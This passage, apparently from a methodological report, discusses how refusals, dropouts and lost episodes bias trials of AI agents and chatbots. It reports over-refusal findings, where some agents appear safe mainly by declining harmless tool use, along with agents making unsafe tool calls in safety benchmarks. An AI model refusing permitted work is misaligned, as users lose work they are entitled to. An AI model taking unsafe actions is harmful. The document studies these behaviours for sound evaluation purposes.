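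Two further tests by Tang and colleagues are closer to a trial because they changed the conditions and kept the models the same. Removing the screenshots from 200 of the cases cut the average unsafe rate from 13.0% to 4.1%, but it also raised the share of cases without a relevant action from 35.3% to 77.0%. Dividing the averages shows that about 20% of relevant actions were unsafe with screenshots and 18% without, so nearly all of the reduction came from agents that could no longer act.

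The other test loosened the prompt's rule on when an agent must ask the user before proceeding. The share of cases without a useful action rose from 30.0% to 46.5% for Gemini but fell from 37.7% to 34.5% for GPT-5.5. An ask-first instruction could likewise change how often the agent makes a clear choice between safe and unsafe actions, and the direction of the change may depend on the model.

Counting non-answers as failures can also cause problems. In *MANAGERBENCH*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) had models choose between a harmful option that met a business goal and a safe one that did not. They scored any failure to choose as incorrect because a safe option was always available. Most models chose in at least 95% of cases, but Gemini-2.5-Pro, limited to 128 reasoning tokens, gave no valid answer in 44.51%. Simhi and colleagues think the limit was probably the cause and advise caution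 with this model's results.

The limited model chose the safe option in 34% of the scenarios that involved harm to people, compared with 56% for the same model without the limit. The whole difference could come from counting non-answers as harmful choices, rather than from reasoning making the model safer. If non-answers were equally common in all parts of the benchmark, the limited model chose the safe option in about 62% of the scenarios it answered.

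Other evaluations leave refusals out. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examined this practice in audits that look for bias in the text of models' answers. They generated 720 responses to prompts about Americans or North Koreans with various mental health conditions. The standard procedure scored 566 responses and dropped 154 refusals, all from Llama 3.1. In one of the two datasets, Llama refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The audit therefore discarded the clearest difference in treatment before measuring bias.

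Including the refusals did not solve the problem, because most of the scoring tools that could tell responses apart rated a polite refusal as unbiased. In the same dataset, with refusals excluded, one language model judge flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03, so bias against North Koreans appeared smaller because Llama refused more often when asked about them. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias found in completed answers.

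Small differences in how a model writes its refusals can affect the count. In the other dataset, Llama wrote "I can't" with a curly apostrophe in twenty of its refusals, all to prompts about North Koreans. A search for the straight apostrophe missed them and put the ratio of refusal rates at 1.15 instead of 1.76. A safety instruction that changes how an agent phrases its refusals could cause the same undercount in one arm of a trial.

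Analysts can test whether their treatment of refusals affects the results by repeating the analysis with another rule. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, asked twenty models to choose between two legitimate courses of action in 224 scenarios, many times each, and scored the values the choices expressed. They excluded 2,658 of 148,500 English responses (1.79%). Only 51 of these were explicit refusals, and most of the rest were blank or unreadable. They then tried 48 versions of the analysis, some of which replaced the excluded responses with the most common answer to the same scenario. This replacement changed their measure of agreement between model rankings, which runs from 0 to 1, by at most 0.0051.

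That is reassuring only about scattered gaps. In 38 cases, a model gave no usable answer to a scenario in any of its 30 runs, so there was no common answer to fill in. These cases account for 1,140 of the missing responses, or 43%, and the alternative analysis filled in only the other 1,518. If a model always refused a certain kind of question, this check would not cover any of those refusals.

Some evaluations report both unsafe behaviour and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), which makes it possible to spot a model that avoids harm by doing very little. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, Command R 7B made unsafe tool calls on only 11% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the five models. But every call it made on those requests was unsafe, and it used its tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. Simhi and colleagues included scenarios in which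 meeting the business goal damaged only cheap furniture or similar objects. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harm to people in 96% of scenarios but chose the option that risked the furniture in only 13%.

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, applied a similar check to something close to a safety intervention, a prompt that warned agents about prohibited actions. They ran twelve agents through the same 1,072 scenarios with this prompt and with one that trusted the agent to work independently. The warning reduced the share of unsafe episodes in most risk categories. They labelled each whole episode safe or unsafe, so refusals stayed in the comparison as safe outcomes, but so did episodes in which the agent achieved nothing. They therefore analysed safety and usefulness jointly in 2,688 episodes. A randomised trial can do the same by including harmless tasks in both arms and reporting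 how often the agent refuses them.

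## People who drop out of AI user studies

People can also refuse, by skipping a question, closing the browser or ignoring the next survey. Unlike an agent, they rarely leave a log of their reasons. Participants in different arms of an AI trial often have very different experiences, such as working with or without an assistant, and those who dislike their assigned arm can leave.

### Why people leave one arm more than another

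Some people give up when they have to work without AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems. One arm had a GPT-5 assistant for the first twelve problems and lost it without warning for the last three. People in that arm skipped 20% of the last three problems, while those who had worked alone throughout skipped 11%. In a larger second experiment, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that chance could explain. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so no outcome was missing.

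A demanding procedure can also discourage participants. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment at a full-day training event, where the intervention arm followed set protocols for working with AI. In the final exercise, 55% of that arm produced no document, compared with 37% of the control arm. Some people had gone home, and others stayed but submitted nothing in time. The intervention arm had just finished a harder version of the previous exercise, and the paper suggests that fatigue or frustration carried over.

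An assistant's manner may also affect dropout, though the evidence is weak. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a six-week study of a fitness-coaching chatbot, 18 people dropped out. Nine had their last conversation with a non-empathetic version, six with a standard version and three with an empathetic one. If all three versions were equally common, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four. The paper instead suggests that people dropped out because the chatbot was repetitive.

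Even a short warning might make people quit a study. In Orchinik and Rand's second study, 7.9% of the control arm did not finish, compared with 10.3% of people who read a general warning about persuasive chatbots and 11.6% of those who read a more specific one. These differences could be due to chance. If they are real, their effect on the results depends on who left. Suspicious people are probably harder to persuade, so if the warning made them quit, the people who stayed would be easier to persuade and the trial would understate the warning's benefit. Orchinik and Rand repeated their pooled analysis without the specific-warning arm and got nearly the same result.

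A more demanding trial arm does not always have higher attrition. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who went without AI assistants for fourteen days were more likely to complete the final survey than people who went without them for one day.

### When the experimenter removes people

An exclusion rule can have the same effect as dropout if the intervention helps people pass it. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues kept only participants who passed an attention check and solved at least three of the first twelve problems. They wanted to exclude people who could not do basic fractions, but people in the AI arm could ask the assistant for the answers. The rules removed 43 of 163 people in the control arm (26%) and 6 of 191 in the AI arm (3%).

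Among those who remained, the AI arm solved 57% of the last three problems and the control arm solved 74%. This 17-point gap could have arisen even if using AI had no effect. Because assignment was random, the rules would probably have excluded about 26% of the AI arm, or about 50 people, if they had worked without help. The rules excluded only six of them. If the other 44 solved none of the last three problems and the remaining 141 solved 74%, like the control arm, the AI arm's average would be about 56%.

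Liu and colleagues point out this problem, and their second experiment fixes it. Everyone first took a short test without AI, and the exclusion rule used that score, which the assistant could not have affected. The experiment now excluded 11.7% of the AI arm and 12.9% of the control arm. The gap on the last three problems shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%) but remained statistically significant. Other changes to the design may explain part of the decrease.

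### METR's study of software developers

The best-documented case of people refusing to work without AI comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems (METR, 2026). Its trial in early 2025 found that experienced open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but announced in February 2026 that the results were unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing.

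The second trial had 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 software projects. The developers chose their own tasks and described each one before a random draw determined whether they could use AI for it. They recorded how long each task took. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

| Trial and developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
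|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR believes AI saved more time than these figures suggest.

Most of the losses came before randomisation. More developers than before declined to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay probably put off others. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, even though the extra eighteen hours would have earned them $900 at $50 an hour.

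These losses came before randomisation, so the arms remain comparable, but the estimates cover only tasks that developers were willing to do without AI. AI probably helps least with those tasks, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the effect across all of the developers' work.

Other losses came after randomisation and can bias the comparison between arms. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI arm, so all of that developer's recorded times come from the AI arm. METR judged this problem less severe than the selection of developers and tasks, but its announcement gives no completion rates by arm.

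To see how the timing of a loss matters, suppose developers have 200 tasks. Half are short and take two hours with or without AI. The other half are long and take ten hours without AI and five with it. If none go missing, random assignment puts 50 of each kind in each arm. But developers might withhold 40 long tasks before assignment, leaving 20 fewer in each arm, or abandon 20 long tasks after learning that they can't use AI for them.

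| | Average time with AI | Average time without AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No losses | 3.5 hours | 6 hours | 42% |
| 40 long tasks withheld before the draw | 3.1 hours | 5 hours | 38% |
| 20 long no-AI tasks abandoned after the draw | 3.5 hours | 5 hours | 30% |

The 38% figure is correct for the tasks developers submitted. The 30% figure is wrong for those tasks because the AI arm still has its full share of long tasks and the no-AI arm does not. In this example, both losses make AI look less useful.

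METR also had trouble measuring time. Some developers did other work while an AI agent worked on a task, so they found it hard to say how long the task had taken them. This problem affects tasks in the AI arm even when no outcomes are missing.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the cases where AI had helped most, which raised the estimate to about 20%. Reanalysis can't recover the times of tasks that nobody submitted, and TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large speed-up, so the 20% figure is an illustration of how much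 selection could hide.

### Designs that might keep people in

METR lists six ways to continue the research. Each deals with some of the losses and leaves or creates other problems.

| Design | Loss it would reduce | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Refusals to join, withheld tasks and unfinished tasks | A short burst of work may not resemble ordinary work |
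| Fixed tasks set by the experimenter | Withheld tasks | Developers can still decline to join or quit |
| Assigning each developer to one arm for all tasks | Some of the withholding of tasks | More developers may refuse to join, and the trial detects effects less well |
| Data on how developers already use AI | Refusals to work without AI | No random assignment |
| Questionnaires | Refusals to work without AI | Developers' estimates of their own speed-up are unreliable |
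| Tests of agents working alone | No participants to lose | They measure the agent's ability, not its help to a developer |

If whole developers are assigned to an arm but still choose their own tasks, someone who knows they must do every task by hand may submit easier ones. That choice would bias the comparison because it would come after randomisation. Using fixed tasks avoids this bias.

METR has since piloted a version of the fixed-task design, published as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026). All participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training code run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

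Everyone in the pilot had an AI model, so nobody had to drop out to avoid working without one. But the result compares two models and does not show how much either helps compared with working alone. In a four-week trial described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), all participants also used a chatbot, so the trial could not separate the effects of chatbot use on loneliness from those of the time of year.

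### Users who leave after a refusal

A safety intervention that makes a chatbot refuse more often may drive users away. In *RAW* (November 2026), Pavel Kireyev estimated how often this happens, using two public collections of conversations with deployed chatbots. The outcome was whether a user sent another message after the chatbot's first reply.

The refusals were not randomised, so simply comparing users who got a refusal with users who got an answer would be misleading. People who make risky requests get more refusals and are also less likely to continue the conversation, whatever the reply. For one model, Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Adjusting for what they had asked reduced the gap to 3 points, which could be due to chance.

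Kireyev's method relies on the randomness in how a language model writes its replies. The same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical request in another. Kireyev compared such conversations, using a numerical representation of the first message's content and a score for how risky it was. The main assumption is

(Y(1), Y(0)) ⊥ T | X

Here T is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not, Y(1) and Y(0) are whether the user would continue after a refusal and after an answer, and X is the recorded content and risk of the message. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Among conversations with the same X, whether the model refuses must be unrelated to whether the user would continue in either case. The method also needs each kind of message to have some chance of a refusal and some chance of an answer.

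The first condition could fail if something not included in X affects whether the model refuses. For example, a user might word a request to trick the model into answering. If the model detects the trick and refuses, and such users are unusually persistent, the estimate will understate how much refusals put people off. Kireyev calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the results. In 6 of the 13 combinations of model and data source precise enough for the main analysis, the factor would have to change the odds of a refusal more than threefold.

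In 7 of those 13 combinations, a refusal lowered the chance that the user continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other 6 showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, compared with 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. The effect also depended on the users. A refusal by GPT-4o lowered the chance by 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but by 2.9 points in a sample with more risky requests.

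Even the largest of these estimates implies a modest difference in attrition between a trial's arms. If an instruction raised the share of conversations with a refusal from 10% to 30%, and each extra refusal lowered the chance of continuing by 17.4 percentage points, the intervention arm would lose about an extra 3.5% of its users. However, all of them would be people whose requests the chatbot refused because of the instruction, and they are likely to be the people who matter most to a safety trial. The estimates also cover only whether someone continues a conversation, on platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, whereas paid participants have more reason to stay.

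### Retention in longer chatbot trials

Two longer trials kept most of their participants and lost similar shares from each arm. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to talk to the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Their counts imply the following retention:

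| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 90 | 93 |
| Completed the 21 days | 78 (87%) | 77 (83%) |
| Answered a follow-up four weeks later | 65 (72%) | 65 (70%) |

Participants earned $110 for completing the study, plus up to $10 a week for using their chatbot or game every day. They knew they might lose their place if they took part on fewer than four days in a week. Of the 28 dropouts, 25 left before the survey on day 14.

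Guingrich and Graziano analysed only the people who finished, as they had preregistered. They found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. On days 7 and 14 the Replika group reported more desire for company and support than the word-game group, but by day 21 the difference had gone. Dropout can't explain this change, because the analysis used the same 155 people throughout. Dropout could still have biased the comparison between the arms, although losses of 12 and 16 people leave less room for bias than many of the losses described earlier. The payments may also have kept people talking to a chatbot they would otherwise have abandoned, so the results describe use by paid participants.

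The second trial directly tested whether a warmer chatbot creates attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of a language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, to talk with every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions made people about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues found no differential attrition between the arms, although one might expect the colder versions to lose more people.

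The length of the commitment also seems to have made little difference. In the four-week trial, 89% of people finished. In a separate trial, the same team asked 1,506 people to have one conversation and return a month later for a final survey, and 87% finished.

Dropout can also distort trends over time. People's ratings of how engaging they found the colder versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 points over twenty sessions. The average could also rise because people who disliked the chatbot left, but an 11% loss would explain the whole increase only if those who left would have rated the chatbot about 33 points lower than those who stayed. The analysis also allowed for a separate starting level and trend for each person, which makes this explanation even less likely.

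Follow-ups after a single conversation can lose people unevenly too. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 924 of the 1,104 people (84%) invited to a follow-up a week later returned. Somewhat fewer came back from the arm that had talked to a chatbot playing a political opponent than from the control arm. The follow-up found no lasting effect, but uneven losses might have hidden one. People who returned were older on average than those who didn't (41 against 36) but had similar political views. Giving more weight to returners who resembled the missing people barely changed the result, though such weights can only correct for characteristics that the experimenters recorded.

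### What practitioners say about retention

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how much AI improves human performance. The median trial they discussed had 110 participants. With 55 people in each arm, five extra dropouts in one arm create a difference in attrition of nine percentage points.

Some researchers choose a smaller, more carefully selected group because its members are more likely to stay. This reduces the risk of attrition bias but makes the result less representative. Practitioners also mention reweighting the remaining data after people leave, as a complement to good design. In longer trials, the AI may also change while people are using it. Even when the experimenter can hold the model fixed, newer models may overtake it. According to METR, four new frontier models appeared during the eight weeks of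 Active Site's laboratory trial.

Rewards for good performance can make a trial more realistic, but they also give people in the control arm a reason to use AI secretly. Practitioners suggest monitoring the control arm and removing anyone who breaks the rules, or letting people confess afterwards without penalty and excluding their data. Both remedies create attrition only in the control arm. Suppose the 15 keenest AI users in a control arm of 100 admit to cheating and the analyst removes them. The AI arm still contains about 15 people like them, so the two arms no longer match. An intention-to-treat analysis would keep them in the control arm, although their AI use would dilute the measured effect.

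## Differential attrition: unequal rates and unequal losses

Attrition is differential when the arms lose different shares of their units or different kinds of unit. Most experimenters check the shares because they are easy to count, but the result can still be badly wrong when both arms lose the same number of episodes.

### The four response types

Every unit belongs to one of four types, depending on whether the experimenter would obtain its outcome in each arm. *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra, 2022) uses these types to determine when attrition biases a trial.

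| Response type | R(1) | R(0) | Share of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always observed | 1 | 1 | a |
| Observed only under the intervention | 1 | 0 | i |
| Observed only under control | 0 | 1 | c |
| Never observed | 0 | 0 | n |

The data do not show a unit's type, since a graded episode in the intervention arm might be always observed or observed only under the intervention. But random assignment gives both arms the same mix of types, apart from chance differences. The attrition rate is therefore n + c in the intervention arm and n + i in the control arm, and the rates are equal whenever c = i.

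The complete-case estimate compares types a and i in the intervention arm with types a and c in the control arm. Whether it is right, and for whom, depends on how those mixtures differ:

- If i and c are both zero, each arm's graded units are the always-observed group, and the estimate is right for that group. It may be wrong for the units that nobody observes.
- If a unit's type is unrelated to its potential outcomes, as when a power cut strikes at random, the estimate is right for all units, even if the attrition rates differ.
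- If i and c are equal and the units in those two types have the same potential outcomes on average, the estimate is right for the mixture of units that each arm observes. Ghanem and colleagues consider this plausible in trials that compare two treatments.

Equal attrition rates guarantee the first case only under monotonicity, the assumption that the intervention changes gradeability in one direction only. Ghanem and colleagues describe a remedial maths programme that would violate this assumption. Weak pupils leave school unless they get the programme, while parents of strong pupils move them to private schools because the programme makes classes larger. Attrition rates could then be equal in both arms, but the programme arm would keep more weak pupils and fewer strong ones than the control arm.

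### Equal losses with a large bias

Suppose an intervention adds detailed logging to agent episodes. Each arm has 1,000 episodes, of which 20% would be harmful with or without the logging. A disk fault destroys the records of 200 random control episodes. In the intervention arm, the logging crashes 200 long episodes, of which 120 (60%) would have been harmful.

The control arm then has 160 harmful episodes among 800 graded ones (20%), and the intervention arm has 80 among 800 (10%). Logging appears to halve the rate of harm, a reduction of 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 13.5), although its true effect is zero and both arms lost 20% of their episodes.

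The response types explain the difference. The disk fault occurs at random, so it would remove a fifth of the episodes that crash under logging and a fifth of the rest.

| Response type | Episodes per 1,000 | Harmful | Arms that grade them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always observed | 640 | 64 (10%) | Both |
| Observed only under the intervention | 160 | 16 (10%) | Intervention |
| Observed only under control | 160 | 96 (60%) | Control |
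| Never observed | 40 | 24 (60%) | Neither |

In the always-observed group, the harm rate is 10% in both arms. Each arm also has 160 other graded episodes, with a harm rate of 60% in the control arm and 10% in the intervention arm. The control arm therefore has 80 more harmful episodes, which account for the entire 10-point difference between the arms.

Some analysis plans would not correct for attrition in this trial. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a plan for an experiment on TikTok and American views of China, provides for corrections only if attrition rates differ significantly between groups (p < 0.05). The result of such a test also depends heavily on sample size. With 55 people in each arm, losing 5 from one and 10 from the other gives a p-value of about 0.17, so a nine-point difference would go uncorrected. With 10,000 in each arm, losses of 5.0% and 5.7% give a p-value of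 about 0.03, so a trivial difference would trigger corrections.

### Working out the direction of the bias

Let m be the share of an arm's outcomes that are missing. The average over the whole arm is

average of all = (1 − m) × average of graded + m × average of missing

which rearranges to

average of graded − average of all = m × (average of graded − average of missing)

The right-hand side is the error in that arm's observed average. Subtracting the control arm's error from the intervention arm's gives the bias in the complete-case estimate. In the logging trial, the intervention arm's error is 0.2 × (10% − 60%), or −10 percentage points. The control arm's error is 0.2 × (20% − 20%), or zero, so the bias is −10 points.

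In a real trial the average of the missing outcomes is unknown, but the reasons for the losses often suggest whether it is higher or lower than the average of the graded outcomes. If an arm's missing units would have scored lower than its graded ones, the arm's observed average is too high. This raises the estimated effect if it happens in the intervention arm and lowers it if it happens in the control arm.

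The direction of attrition bias is easy to get wrong. If control participants drop out because they find the tasks hardest, the remaining control group is more skilled. When the outcome is performance and AI improves it, this makes the apparent benefit of AI smaller. Kelly and colleagues use the same example in a list of threats to AI trials, but they say the dropout inflates the apparent AI effect.

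For example, suppose control participants' scores would average 60 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and AI adds 10 points to everyone's score. If the weakest fifth of the control arm leaves, the rest average 63.5, and the measured benefit falls from 10 points to 6.5. The effect would look larger only if AI lowered scores. If AI took 10 points off every score, the same dropouts would make the measured loss 13.5 points. METR's trial understated any benefit of AI if its developers mostly abandoned long tasks when they could not use AI.

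The direction of the bias matters for safety when a trial measures whether a model helps novices do something dangerous. If the weakest people in the control arm drop out, the trial understates the model's help and makes the model look safer than it is. An analyst who expected the opposite bias would mistake a small measured effect for an upper limit on that help.

### Counting losses by arm and reason

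Kelly and colleagues ask for a flow diagram in the style of CONSORT, the standard reporting checklist for randomised trials, and for the number of exclusions with the reason for each. A table can hold the same information. Here is one for the ask-first trial, which lost 100 control episodes and 200 intervention episodes, with invented reasons:

| | Control arm | Ask-first arm |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
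| Setup failed before the agent started | 40 | 40 |
| Timed out with no harm logged | 30 | 130 |
| Crashed and left no log | 25 | 25 |
| Log unreadable to the grader | 5 | 5 |
| Gradeable | 900 | 800 |

All of the extra losses are timeouts. If the tasks that time out are riskier than average, losing them exaggerates the fall in harm. An experimenter could investigate those tasks and leave the setup failures alone. In the logging trial, a table like this would list 200 disk faults in one arm and 200 crashes in the other. The difference in causes should worry a reader even though the totals match.

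For trials with people, Kelly and colleagues recommend holding exit interviews and analysing withdrawals by arm. They also suggest treating unequal dropout as a possible sign of harm, since participants may leave because the AI system upset them or made their work worse.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents ran online accounts with randomly assigned locations, ages and genders. Some accounts risked a ban partway through. The researchers compared how many days the 826 accounts stayed active and found no evidence of a difference between treatments. This comparison would not detect whether the treatments lost different kinds of account. The researchers also argue that failures to create an account cannot cause bias, because accounts with the same persona and treatment are interchangeable copies.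 That argument holds for accounts that never started and for sandboxes that fail during setup, but not for bans, which may depend on what an agent did.

### Comparing baseline data

Another check uses data recorded before assignment. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 tasks in each arm of the logging trial are long. After the losses, about 200 of the 800 graded control episodes are long (25%), compared with 50 of the 800 in the intervention arm (6%). The difference is even larger among the missing episodes, of which 25% are long in the control arm and 100% in the intervention arm. An experimenter who had recorded only the programming language of each task might miss this imbalance.

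Ghanem and colleagues recommend including the missing units in the comparison, preferably on the outcome itself, measured at baseline. Their test has two versions. For the complete-case estimate to hold for the units that remain, baseline outcomes should match between arms among those units and, separately, among the missing ones. For it to hold for everyone in the trial, baseline outcomes should match across all four groups, the remaining and missing units in each arm.

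They illustrate this with Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor households whose children attended school and whose members visited health centres. The evaluation randomly assigned whole localities to the programme or to control. These are the baseline figures for people who later remained in the data or went missing, pooled over three follow-up surveys:

| Baseline outcome | Remained, Progresa | Remained, control | Missing, Progresa | Missing, control |
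|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children enrolled in school | 87.8% | 87.4% | 61.5% | 60.5% |
| Adults in paid work | 46.3% | 46.8% | 47.2% | 48.6% |

Baseline enrolment was similar across the arms, both among the children who remained and among those who went missing, so the test gives no reason to doubt the estimated 4.6-point rise in enrolment for the children who remained. But the missing children were much less likely to be in school at baseline, and the second version of the test rejects the hypothesis that the result extends to everyone. For paid work, neither version shows a problem, so a trial can have an attrition problem for one outcome but not another.

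Few researchers test for attrition bias this way. Ghanem and colleagues reviewed 96 field experiments in economics, where attrition averaged 15%. Among those that lost at least 1% of their outcomes, 79% compared attrition rates and 61% compared baseline characteristics. Most of the baseline comparisons left out the units with missing outcomes. Many covered a long list of variables, 17 on average, without correcting for the number of tests. With 17 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 58%. Ghanem and colleagues advise choosing a few relevant variables in advance.

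Passing a test for baseline imbalance is only weak evidence that attrition was random, because a small trial may be unable to detect an imbalance and people may leave for reasons that arise after baseline. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026), a study without random assignment at a US state transport department, compares staff who answered surveys before and after an AI pilot with staff who answered only the first. The two groups' initial ratings of AI's usefulness differed by 0.15 points (p = 0.31), and other ratings were similarly close. The study concludes that attrition was largely random. But someone who tried the tool, found it useless and skipped the second survey could have started with the same expectations as everyone else.

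Agents have no baseline survey, but before the trial an experimenter can run every task several times without the intervention and record how often each one ends in harm. Comparing those rates would expose the problem in the logging trial if some tasks are reliably more dangerous than others.

### Dropping matched pairs

If each task runs once in each arm, an analyst can drop both episodes whenever one is missing, so that both arms keep the same tasks. Researchers have disagreed about whether this reduces or increases attrition bias. *Revisiting the Analysis of Matched-Pair and Stratified Experiments* (2022) finds that it can help in some circumstances but gives little protection in general.

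In the logging trial, dropping pairs could remove the bias or leave it unchanged, depending on what causes the crashes. If the task determines whether logging crashes the agent, dropping pairs leaves about 640 tasks with a harm rate of 10% in each arm, and the bias disappears. If instead all the tasks are alike and a crash depends on what the agent happens to do in that run, the control partner of a crashed run is an ordinary run with a 20% chance of harm. Dropping these partners leaves the control rate at 20% and the intervention rate at 10%, so the bias remains.

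### Comparing the spread of outcomes

Losing participants from one end of a distribution reduces the spread of the remaining scores. In the AI trial described above, the weakest fifth of the control arm left, which raised that arm's average by 3.5 points and reduced its standard deviation from 10 to about 7.6. The AI arm lost nobody, so its standard deviation stayed at 10. If AI adds the same amount to everyone's score, both arms should have the same spread, so a gap this large suggests that dropout depended on how well people would have done.

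The spread of outcomes can differ between arms because of dropout or because AI helps some people more than others. Baseline scores can help separate these explanations, because AI cannot have affected them. If the people who remain in the control arm also have an unusually narrow range of baseline scores, dropout is the more likely cause. Equal spreads do not rule out bias, though, and comparing spreads adds nothing for yes-or-no outcomes such as harm, because the rate alone determines the spread.

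### Thresholds from education research

The What Works Clearinghouse, which rates education studies for the US Department of Education, sets numerical limits for attrition. It uses a model to predict bias from the overall attrition rate and the difference in attrition rates between arms. Attrition counts as low if the predicted bias is under 0.05 standard deviations of the outcome. Reviewers apply a cautious limit if the intervention could affect who stays in the study, as a programme to prevent school dropout could, and an optimistic limit if that is unlikely.

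What Works Clearinghouse's *WWC Standards Brief for Attrition* gives an example with 20% attrition in the intervention group and 10% in the comparison group, the same rates as in the ask-first trial. These rates fail the stricter limit but pass the looser one. The stricter limit would apply to the ask-first trial because waiting for an answer can make an agent time out. The trial would therefore fail and could not earn the top rating, and the researchers would have to deal with any baseline differences between the remaining groups. The trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people gave up AI assistants, lost 14% of one arm and 26% of the other and would fail both limits.

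The logging trial would pass both, with 20% attrition overall and no difference between arms. At a harm rate of 20%, the standard deviation is 0.4, so the Clearinghouse's tolerance of 0.05 standard deviations equals 2 percentage points. The actual bias is 10 points, five times the tolerance. The model's assumptions about how strongly attrition relates to outcomes come from education trials, and a software fault that affects only long tasks can create a much stronger relationship than pupils' absences on test day do.

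Two of the Clearinghouse's other rules apply more easily to AI safety trials. Outcomes that analysts fill in with estimates still count as missing. If analysts exclude units for a reason the intervention could have affected, the Clearinghouse no longer treats the study as a proper randomised trial. Its example is a programme to improve attendance whose evaluators leave out pupils with many absences. Leaving out agents that ignored the ask-first instruction would be the same mistake.

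### Evidence from completed trials

There is little evidence on how often attrition distorts real trials. Clark, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Does attrition introduce bias in randomised trials*, examined 37 trials funded by the Education Endowment Foundation in the UK. They compared the arms' pre-intervention test scores, first for all the pupils randomised and then only for those in the final analysis. If attrition had removed different kinds of pupil from each arm, the gaps between arms should have varied more from trial to trial in the second comparison. They found no variation beyond chance in either comparison.

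This suggests that attrition did not seriously unbalance prior attainment in these trials. However, the measure of variation would not detect an imbalance that was the same size in every trial, and prior scores cannot reveal losses that depend on how pupils responded to the intervention. Clark and colleagues call for a larger sample. The result is also hard to transfer to AI trials, where the intervention often causes the losses by slowing an agent down or taking away a tool that people want.

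### Monitoring a trial while it runs

Experimenters can act on some losses before the trial ends. Kelly and colleagues recommend a dashboard that tracks completion and attrition by arm, with thresholds set in advance for reviewing the data, pausing enrolment or stopping the trial. Experimenters should log every decision they make in response. In the logging trial, a dashboard with attrition rates alone would have shown 20% in each arm, so a trial with agents should also track the reason for each loss and the type of task. If the experimenters then fix the fault, they change the intervention and should report results from before and after the fix separately.

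Experimenters can arrange for some losses to happen before random assignment. *The Online Laboratory* (2010), a guide to experiments with online workers, recommends starting with a "hook" phase that is the same for everyone. People who are likely to quit then do so before they learn their arm, and those who remain have already invested effort and have a reason to finish. Combined with plenty of upfront information, this consistently brought attrition close to zero in the guide's own experiments. In trials with AI agents, an experimenter can start each sandbox, load the task and confirm that the tools respond before assigning the arm.

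## What intention-to-treat analysis requires when outcomes are missing

Intention-to-treat analysis keeps every unit in the arm it was randomly assigned to, even if the unit later crashes, drops out or doesn't receive its assigned treatment.

### Why analysts keep units in their assigned arm

The argument has four steps:

1. Random assignment makes the arms alike at the start, apart from chance, even in features that nobody recorded.
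2. Later events, such as crashes and ignored instructions, can depend on the arm.
3. An analyst who drops or moves units because of those events may therefore end up comparing different kinds of unit.
4. Keeping every unit in its assigned arm preserves the original balance, so any difference in outcomes comes from the assignment or from chance.

The last step holds only if the experimenter has an outcome for every unit. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues note in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) that intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of assignment under essentially no assumptions when there are no missing data.

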